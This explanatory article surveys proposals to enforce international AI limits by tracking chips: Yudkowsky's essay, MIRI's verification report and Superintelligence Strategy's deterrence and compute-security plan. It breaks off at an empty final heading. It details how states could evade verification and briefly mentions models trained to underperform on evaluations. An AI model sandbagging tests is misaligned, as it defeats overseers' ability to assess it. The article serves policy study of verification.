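# AI Safety Advocates' Proposals to Enforce International AI Limits by Tracking Chips

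## Yudkowsky's 2023 call to track every GPU, and why chips can be counted

In AI policy, chip tracking means recording where the specialised processors behind advanced AI are and who holds them. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want governments to use these records to enforce an international limit on the technology. The idea reached a wide public on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that included the sentence "Track all GPUs sold." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips most companies use to train and run large AI models.

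Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. He has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to, and many in the field consider him one of its founders. His essay responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

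Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he granted that such a pause would be better than none, but thought the letter understated the danger. He expected the first AI far smarter than humans, if built with anything like present methods, to kill everyone on Earth. He argued that researchers could not learn from a failed attempt, as engineers normally do, because nobody would survive it. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to bring AI to where it stood in 2023, and he guessed that making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long, and thirty years is sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

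Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments and militaries would get no exemption, partly because China would have to see that the United States was not using the ban to get ahead. He could imagine an exception for AIs trained only on biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters (warehouses of linked chips where companies train their strongest models) and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would immediately make international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

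Counting chips is meant to expose that last kind of cluster. Yudkowsky's four-word proposal doesn't explain this, but the next sentence begins "If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", which suggests this purpose. A large cluster takes thousands of factory-made chips. If every chip has a known buyer, a secret cluster would leave some chips unaccounted for. Yudkowsky (2026) later explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the count has to cover the whole world because, if data centres were legal only in Iceland, companies could build the fatal system there.

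### What a chip count measures

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need, and "compute" is the usual word for the computing power such chips supply. Companies use it in two ways. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for example to answer a user's question. The unit of account is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP:

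total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 is the standard chip for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its peak speed as 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. A company running 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of peak would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take 300 days. An inspector can therefore use a chip count to estimate how fast somebody could train a model, but enforcing a limit on the size of training runs also requires records of how long the chips ran and how they were used.

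Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI trends, divides each chip's peak eight-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because chips in use often fall short of their specifications.

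Building a model takes algorithms and data as well as chips, but chips are easier to track, mainly because they are physical objects. Algorithms and data are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost and send across a border in seconds. A chip is in one place at a time, and whoever wants ten thousand of them has to buy them from somebody, house them and power them. The power alone is hard to hide at scale. The chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Large clusters are therefore easier to track than single chips, which are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase.

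Yudkowsky's 2026 essay adds the argument that the supply of chips limits AI, because buyers want more than Nvidia can sell. The Earth has plenty of places for a data centre, he wrote, and companies and researchers can be replaced. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer bought, and if one scientist missed a discovery, another would make it some months later. If he is right, a limit on chips would constrain AI in a way that a limit on any one company would not.

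Counting chips does not show what they are used for, since the same hardware does both training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving its users. A government that wanted to stop research and training but let companies keep serving users would learn little from a chip count.

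### A supply chain with few makers

AI chips are easier to count because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no factories for them and sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. For its most advanced processes, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are sold only by ASML of the Netherlands. Each finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

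TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure includes other chips, such as phone processors, so it probably understates TSMC's share of AI chips. Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, which also reported that processors for AI servers kept TSMC's advanced lines full.

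Three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a key component of AI chips. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK hynix had 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent. By October, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that Samsung had moved ahead, with 8.7 billion dollars of HBM revenue in the third quarter against 7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein worked from South Korean export statistics, telling the two companies apart by the provinces where they make or package the memory (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Outsiders with customs data can therefore already track HBM by company and month, though they can't track single parts.

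Because production is so concentrated, a few governments (chiefly the American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean) could require a count of chips at the source without the buyers' consent. They could not cover every chip this way, because Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC can make them in China without ASML's most advanced machines. A count that left out China's production would omit chips made in the country whose cooperation Yudkowsky thought most necessary.

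### The dispute over force

The essay came up at a White House press briefing, but public argument focused on the airstrikes. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* misreported this as a call for the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that would not stop. In a note of 31 March, which now accompanies a copy of the TIME essay, Yudkowsky explained that he meant an exchange the other country might start after a conventional strike on its data centre. He wanted to keep the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons.

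Yudkowsky had contributed to the confusion before the essay by talking off the cuff on a podcast about a treaty between the United States and China backed by nuclear weapons. In 2026, commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* brought up the remark again, along with his apology and his statement that he did not endorse it as policy.

More serious critics understood him correctly and still objected, many of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people concerned about AI risk often debate policy. One argued that someone who thinks doom is more than 99 percent likely on the present course can accept a much higher risk of nuclear war to avoid it, but that someone who puts the chance below 20 percent, as the commenter believed most AI experts do, should find the plan insane. Another warned that people whose estimates are far outside the range of expert opinion should be wary of extreme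 measures based on them, but conceded that advising governments is milder than acting directly, because governments also hear from everybody else.

Whether to support a credible threat of strikes depends less on a person's estimate of the chance of extinction than the first critic supposed. It depends more on how much the threat would lower that chance, compared with how much it would raise the chance of nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could favour the threat if it halved the danger and almost never had to be carried out, and even someone who puts it at 99 percent should reject the threat if the strikes would only delay extinction by a year. Nobody in the thread had good estimates of either change, and Yudkowsky offered none.

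His defenders replied that he was just being frank about what arms control involves. A state that openly built biological weapons would expect pressure from the countries that have banned them, even if it had never signed the ban. Diplomacy would come first, then probably sanctions, and force only if both failed. Once the major powers had agreed, smaller countries might well give in long before force was used.

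But his proposal would also allow force against countries that have not joined the treaty, and on this point his critics have the stronger argument. One commenter knew of no treaty that allows force against a country outside it, except when that country attacks first. Yudkowsky had already granted that such a policy would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which the same commenter thought right but unlawful. Others on the forum added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and pointed out that neither raid led to war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the two cases are weak evidence that a strike on a nuclear-armed country would not lead to war.

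The dispute resumed in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Doom Debates' *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's language had helped bring about such an attack. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is in large part Yudkowsky's reply. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from attacks by individuals. He condemns such attacks and adds that they would leave every other AI company running. He also recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the original article.

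Yudkowsky also considered a hard case in which North Korea, with perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He said other states should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but would go ahead despite the risk. The example clarifies his position, but the plan remains risky because it depends on North Korea's leaders reasoning as he expects.

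### Who counts, and what

If governments rely on intelligence agencies to decide which data centres to strike, an inaccurate record of chips may lead them to bomb a data centre that complies with the limits or miss one that breaks them. In his essay, Yudkowsky did not name anyone to keep that record. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's database, which its staff assemble from financial reports, company statements and press coverage because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In most of its 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI also does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, which are the chips an enforcer would most want to find. An official registry could presumably be more accurate if it required manufacturers to provide serial numbers, but some authority would first need the right to inspect their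 records.

Tracking only "GPUs sold" would miss a great deal of computing power. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which are not GPUs, and it did not sell them until 2026, keeping them for its own data centres. Epoch AI found that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

Yudkowsky also did not say how anyone would detect cheating once a chip had left the factory. A sales record names the first buyer, who may resell the chip or rent it out. OpenAI rents its computing capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so sales records would name those companies rather than OpenAI. Finding out where a chip is now and what it is being used for requires inspecting the site or getting a trustworthy signal from the hardware, and the essay mentions neither.

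Closing the large clusters would leave their owners with the chips, and in 2023 Yudkowsky did not say whether they should surrender them, destroy them or be paid for them. A first inventory could start with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The remaining 29 percent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is more than four million, enough for hundreds of clusters the size of the 10,000-chip example above. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock at around 20 million by May 2026. That year Yudkowsky proposed gathering all such chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, a job that grows as more chips ship. OpenAI alone went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

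## How MIRI's 2024 report proposed to verify a treaty through chips

Yudkowsky's essay did not explain how to catch a country that cheated after its chips had left the factory. Two MIRI researchers took up that problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024), which reviewed ways one government could check that another was keeping an agreement on AI. They wrote in their own names and did not cover enforcement.

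MIRI's 2024 report examined three verification goals: finding out where AI chips are, checking that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are genuine. MIRI chose these goals to illustrate the range of methods and doesn't claim that a treaty should have exactly these goals. Many of the same methods would also help verify a global pause, which the report lists among more ambitious goals.

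Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, with a worldwide resolve like that of the United States after 9/11. They also assume that some governments will cheat. A state may believe that everyone is safer if everyone slows down and still run a secret project, because it would keep the benefits of a stronger AI while the whole world shared the risk. Such a state could spend billions of dollars on deception, and it would have physical possession of the chips. A company would hesitate to make its training 20 percent slower to disguise it as inference, but a government could easily accept the delay. Scher and Thiergart therefore look for methods that make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

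### Why track chips and not data centres

Governments could instead look for the buildings that house the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, lists several methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, including checking satellite and thermal images, power consumption, customs records and large financial transactions. These methods might well reveal a site with 100,000 H100s, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would reveal the same chips spread over 20 sites.

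Companies usually train a large model in one data centre or a few, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But researchers in distributed training keep finding ways to train a model across distant sites that exchange less data, and Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, while about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A government could afford to split a training run this way even if that made it 30 percent more expensive.

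Better algorithms would also force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken around 1,000 in 2024.

Chips are easier to track because the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 factories. Tracking them also avoids the need to inspect the many data centres that have no AI chips. AI used less than a fifth of all data-centre power in 2024, and some of the other data centres house classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect. Scher and Thiergart would still have intelligence agencies look for hidden sites, but they don't expect verification to depend much on that search.

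### The first count and what follows it

Each country would first declare its data centres that hold AI chips. Owners would enter every chip in a register, with its identity and location, and update the entry when they sold the chip. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. After that, cameras would watch the chips, and monitors would check everything that entered or left the building, as the START nuclear treaty allowed at some weapons sites. New chips would enter the register at the factory, and each firm that handled them would record the transfer until they reached a declared site. Scher and Thiergart also proposed moving chips into fewer, larger data centres, which people could still use remotely.

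The first count of chips is the weak point because inspectors can confirm that a declared chip is present but can't see one that nobody declared. Millions of AI chips already existed in late 2024 with no central record. Sales records, spies and whistleblowers could lead inspectors to many of them, but the treaty would probably begin with an unknown number of chips still hidden.

Inspectors and cameras could start work within a year using existing technology, but it would be politically difficult for a government to let foreigners into its most valuable data centres. Chips that report their own location would require much less access and might reveal only their general area, but Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away.

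### Locating a chip by signal delay

The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them travelling in each direction:

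maximum distance = (10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip must be inside a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around the server. Using several servers gives several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

The fullest account is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It recommends locating chips by signal delay rather than GPS, which a cheat can fake with about 200 dollars of equipment. The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, and so defines a circle that must contain it. A cheat can slow the reply, but that only widens the circle, and a regulator can treat any chip that replies too slowly as unverified. However, chips can also reply slowly when no one is cheating, because internet traffic takes detours. One packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050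 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. If regulators correct for ordinary detours to get a tighter circle, a state can lease a private fibre line with fewer delays and make the chip seem closer than it is.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the overlapping-circles method on cloud GPUs and rejected any claimed location outside the overlap. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, so that location was evidently wrong. An accidental error like this is easy to discard, but deliberate deception is a more serious problem. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

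These methods locate whichever device answers the server. If a state can extract the secret key from a chip, it can put the key in a decoy at the declared site and move the real chip elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 contains such a key, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports successful demonstrations with H100s. But Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, so a demonstration with a cooperative owner is little evidence that the method would work against a hostile state. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under a million dollars for several years and recommended it against smugglers, but acknowledged that a sophisticated adversary could probably get around it.

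Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to do without the key. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time using the better match of two runs.

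A registry would have to tell apart millions of chips, though. Timing is also a problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who finished 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and they call for more attempts to break the method.

### Accounting for chip-hours

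Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still need to know what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart proposed that each data centre keep a register of the work its chips do, prove that as much of the register as possible is accurate, and show that the remaining chip time is too short to have been used to violate the treaty.

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 performs about 2.85 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a banned run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. The operator submits this invented account:

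| Use during the year | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inference, on chips with restricted connections | 50.0 |
| Permitted training, confirmed by inspectors | 30.0 |
| Switched off | 3.0 |
| Unexplained | 4.6 |
| Total | 87.6 |

The operator still fails after explaining 95 percent of the year, because the remaining 4.6 million chip-hours are enough for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state with ten such data centres would need to hide only 0.4 percent of their time.

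Inspectors could confirm declared training by repeating parts of it, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, match each snapshot to a transcript, and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether they produced the snapshot. The sample can be fairly small. If one chip in 100 took part in a banned run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

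Shavit acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Once somebody had trained a forbidden model, copies could spread undetected and run on consumer hardware.

Re-running also needs a data centre that both sides trust. The transcripts contain the model itself, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Each side would have to believe that the data centre could not leak the transcripts and that no supplier had built a back door into its chips. Scher and Thiergart thought building that trust might take years of joint work.

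A successful re-run confirms only that the work took place, not how many hours it needed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else. If the permitted training in the table needed only 20 million of its 30 million chip-hours, the other 10 million would be enough for nearly three banned runs.

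### Slowing the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a method that doesn't require anyone to see the code. During training, groups of chips must share their proposed changes to the weights. During inference, a group mostly receives and sends text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore let data centres connect chips at full speed within small groups, or pods, and allow only a very slow connection between pods.

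The report gives an example for pods of 128 H100s, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, a pod would need at most about 85 kilobytes of text per second, around 1.5 million times less.

Distributed training narrows the gap by reducing how much data must be exchanged. Researchers had trained small models with 100 or more steps between exchanges, and others had compressed the exchanged data about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheater could combine the two methods and train with only 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would make even this efficient training about 100 times slower.

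At that speed, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the report proposes allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use this window to exchange training results, but by then each would have trained alone for nearly 28,000 steps. The experiments that the report cites tested no more than 500 steps between exchanges.

Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and with cameras, though they would also have to rule out hidden radio links. The limit would block many uses that produce images or video. A more serious weakness is that it targets training in which the chips spend most of their time adjusting weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, can use most of its compute to generate text and only a little to learn from it. The slow links would barely hinder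 such training, because most of the work is inference.

### Secure processors and model tests

Another option is to put a small, secure computer next to each AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The computer could log the chip's memory, restrict which other chips the AI chip can connect to, or disable it when a licence expires, as some plans against chip smuggling also propose. Engineers could add such boxes to existing chips, and a regulator could update the rules remotely. If the boxes were secure enough, inspectors might not need to know where the chips were. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design.

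Scher and Thiergart's last goal is authentic model evaluations, which test what an AI can do. A country could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. To detect this, a protected area of the chip could compute a short code from the model's weights and program, and inspectors could compare the code from the test with the code from normal use. Matching codes would show that they had tested the right model, but the test might still miss some of its abilities if the developer had trained it to perform badly on purpose or the testers didn't know what to look for. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report says that AI abilities are still advancing faster than evaluators can test them.

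### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, but that most of the methods needed years of research first. These were their estimates in late 2024:

| Method | What inspectors need | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register, site visits and chip counts | Entry to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between pods | Entry and cameras, no code | Under 2 years |
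| Secure processor added to existing chips | Temporary access to each chip | 1–3 years |
| Location by signal delay | A secure key in each chip | 2–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Models, data and code, in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |

MIRI argued in its 2024 report that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can read the code don't need a special chip to tell them what it does. This is true, but it replaces an engineering problem with a political one, since rival governments would be least willing to give access to their code. The report's assumption of strong political will therefore matters most if a treaty comes soon, before the less intrusive methods are ready.

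Later studies mostly agree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, went further into how the methods would fit together. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

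- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and they failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, some would fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how effective these layers are. They also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research advances considerably. The layers that depend on people could start sooner.

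Baker and colleagues also separate checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing, and point out that a cheater will use whichever kind of computing is less well guarded. Much of the technical work helps only with declared computing. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how its owner used it. The proposal explicitly leaves out undeclared chips, so it would not help inspectors find a hidden cluster.

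Baker and colleagues also do not think that verification can hold a fixed limit forever. As chips and algorithms improve, a banned run will need less hardware, until inspectors can no longer detect it. They would use the time before then to prepare defences against the new abilities, and they suggest limiting chip manufacturing, and perhaps large algorithmic experiments, if governments need longer. Scher and Thiergart expected their own methods to fail against a superintelligent AI, which might find ways to make advanced chips outside the monitored supply chain.

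## Superintelligence Strategy's plan to keep chips from rogue actors, and the Chip Security Act

Scher and Thiergart worried most about governments that cheat on a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) also calls for officials to know where every advanced AI chip is, but mainly to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training models. They expect the United States and China to keep developing AI, and they reject a moratorium.

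### Deterrence between superpowers

To deter superpowers, Superintelligence Strategy relies on a threat it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence would endanger every other state if it lost control of it, and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that understands this should not expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

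The rivals would begin with spying. They might then secretly corrupt a model's weights or make its GPUs fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the site's power and cooling. Missile strikes are among the most extreme options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centre for protection, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

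Yudkowsky would also have allowed strikes on data centres, but to enforce one rule that applied to everybody. Under MAIM, each state decides which foreign projects it cannot tolerate, and Washington and Beijing may well decide differently. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to tell each other in advance what they would do and when. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

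Chip records play a supporting role in deterrence, because a spy inside an AI company would learn more about a training run than anyone could from a register of its hardware. But deterrence works only on those who fear retaliation. The paper's example of a group that AI could make far more dangerous is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers would have the advantage, because an engineered virus could spread before anyone had a cure, and power grid operators can take years to install security updates. They therefore propose nonproliferation, which means denying such groups the chips and models they would need.

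### The case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt, whether it starts immediately or once tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking. They argue that militaries want those abilities and will not give them up just because a rival promises to do the same. A treaty without verification would be "toothless", they say, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and keep going itself. They add that states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.

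This is a good argument against a voluntary pause. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, which included force, and against a treaty with the checks that Scher and Thiergart had described four months earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends inspections, cameras in data centres, and sabotage against those who go too far, which are much of what it finds missing from a moratorium. These measures don't address its point about motive, which is that governments that want superintelligence more than they fear it won't sign a ban, or won't keep it. MIRI's researchers assumed that governments would fear it more, and better ways of tracking chips can't show which side is right.

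### How compute security would work

Superintelligence Strategy uses "compute security" to mean ensuring that AI chips go to legitimate users and stay with them. For example, if a cloud company in Singapore wanted to buy 1,000 chips, the seller would first apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application would identify the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer planned. Companies with a good record might not need a licence, provided they reported every resale and move. Officials could then track chips beyond the first buyer.

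Officers would then visit the data centre. If the company had secretly sent 200 of its 1,000 chips elsewhere, the officers would find only 800. Between visits, cameras built to reveal tampering would show whether the declared chips were still there. A company caught diverting chips could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on further purchases. Officials would also have to confirm that chips declared broken or obsolete were out of use, or the company could write off 50 working chips and sell them.

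Hendrycks and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such searches would find even a large cluster split among many sites, and a rogue actor would probably have far fewer chips. A thousand H100s would draw about 1.2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary buildings.

The second half of the plan puts controls in the chip's firmware, the code closest to the hardware, which the manufacturer can update. With one such control, geofencing, a chip could estimate its position from signal delays and shut down or slow down outside its permitted area. Superintelligence Strategy gives an expected accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres and describes this as enough to identify the country. That would distinguish Singapore from China, but it might not distinguish China from Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres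 from the Chinese border.

A smuggler could disconnect a chip that only reports its location and keep using it. Periodic authorisation would prevent this by requiring the chip to regularly receive a new cryptographic signature from its supplier. Without one, the chip would stop working, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. The supplier could refuse to sign if the chip had moved or somebody had tampered with it.

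Firmware could also limit what a working chip does. The chip might connect only to others on an approved list, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips could not join them into a cluster. The firmware might allow inference but require permission for training, although reinforcement learning blurs that distinction. Manufacturers could also add physical seals and motion sensors that disable a chip or alert the authorities.

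These last controls could help enforce a treaty as well as curb smuggling, but for a treaty they would have to withstand a government's attempts to defeat them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim perfect security. They aim to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and would keep ordinary export controls. MIRI similarly judges firmware tracking useful against private smugglers but weak against determined states. A state can take chips apart in a laboratory, extract their keys and spend years looking for flaws, and it needs to succeed only once per chip design. Private smugglers have less time and money for this work.

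Chips already in use are also a problem, because an owner who wants to avoid the controls will not install the update. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as companies replace old chips with new ones that have the controls built in. They do not discuss the risk that whoever holds the signing keys could switch off a law-abiding customer's data centre, by mistake or on a government's orders. That risk gives foreign buyers a reason to prefer chips without the feature.

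### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Superintelligence Strategy proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The comparison is apt in some ways, since both are physical and very hard to make, and the quantity of each matters. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules on nuclear exports, track shipments and measure the quantity before and after transit, and they could count chips in the same way. Chips also have an advantage for regulators because, unlike uranium, they can be designed to report their location and stop working if stolen.

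*Superintelligence Strategy* supports its claim that quantity matters by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation is relevant to people who train models, but a terrorist group would be more likely to copy a finished one, and would then need only enough chips to run it. The stolen weights would replace most of the computing that went into the model. In this respect chips are unlike uranium, which a group would still need after stealing a bomb design.

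Superintelligence Strategy makes compute security only one of three barriers. It would also protect model weights and have AI companies screen users and block dangerous requests. It does not propose securing the weights against a rival superpower, because that could take years and would drive out Chinese nationals, who at most American AI companies make up a double-digit percentage of researchers. According to the paper, the open release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by China, because the release could never be reversed.

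The comparison between chips and enriched uranium also becomes less accurate over time. Physics sets roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. If that number falls by two-thirds a year, the estimate Scher and Thiergart used, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 40 in five years, few enough to fit in a van. A control that stops rogue actors from training a dangerous model will therefore work for only some years, depending on how small a cluster officials can reliably find.

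Unlike uranium, chips can be used over the internet. *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* (박, 2026) describes how Chinese companies can use advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres remotely, without buying any. Even if every chip in such a data centre is where its licence says it should be, an inspector would also need to know who the customers are.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite nuclear history as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left poorly secured enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. The United States, acting in its own interest, started the Nunn–Lugar programme to help keep them from reaching anyone else. If the United States guards its chips with similar care, they argue, China may be persuaded to do the same, since neither country gains from a terrorist having powerful AI.

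Superintelligence Strategy is probably right about that shared interest. But Washington is trying to deprive China of advanced chips, whereas it was not trying to deprive Russia of uranium. The paper's own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China, which is a superpower and not a rogue actor in the paper's sense. A Chinese official could reasonably see the chip register as both protection against terrorists and a way to hold China back.

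### The Chip Security Act

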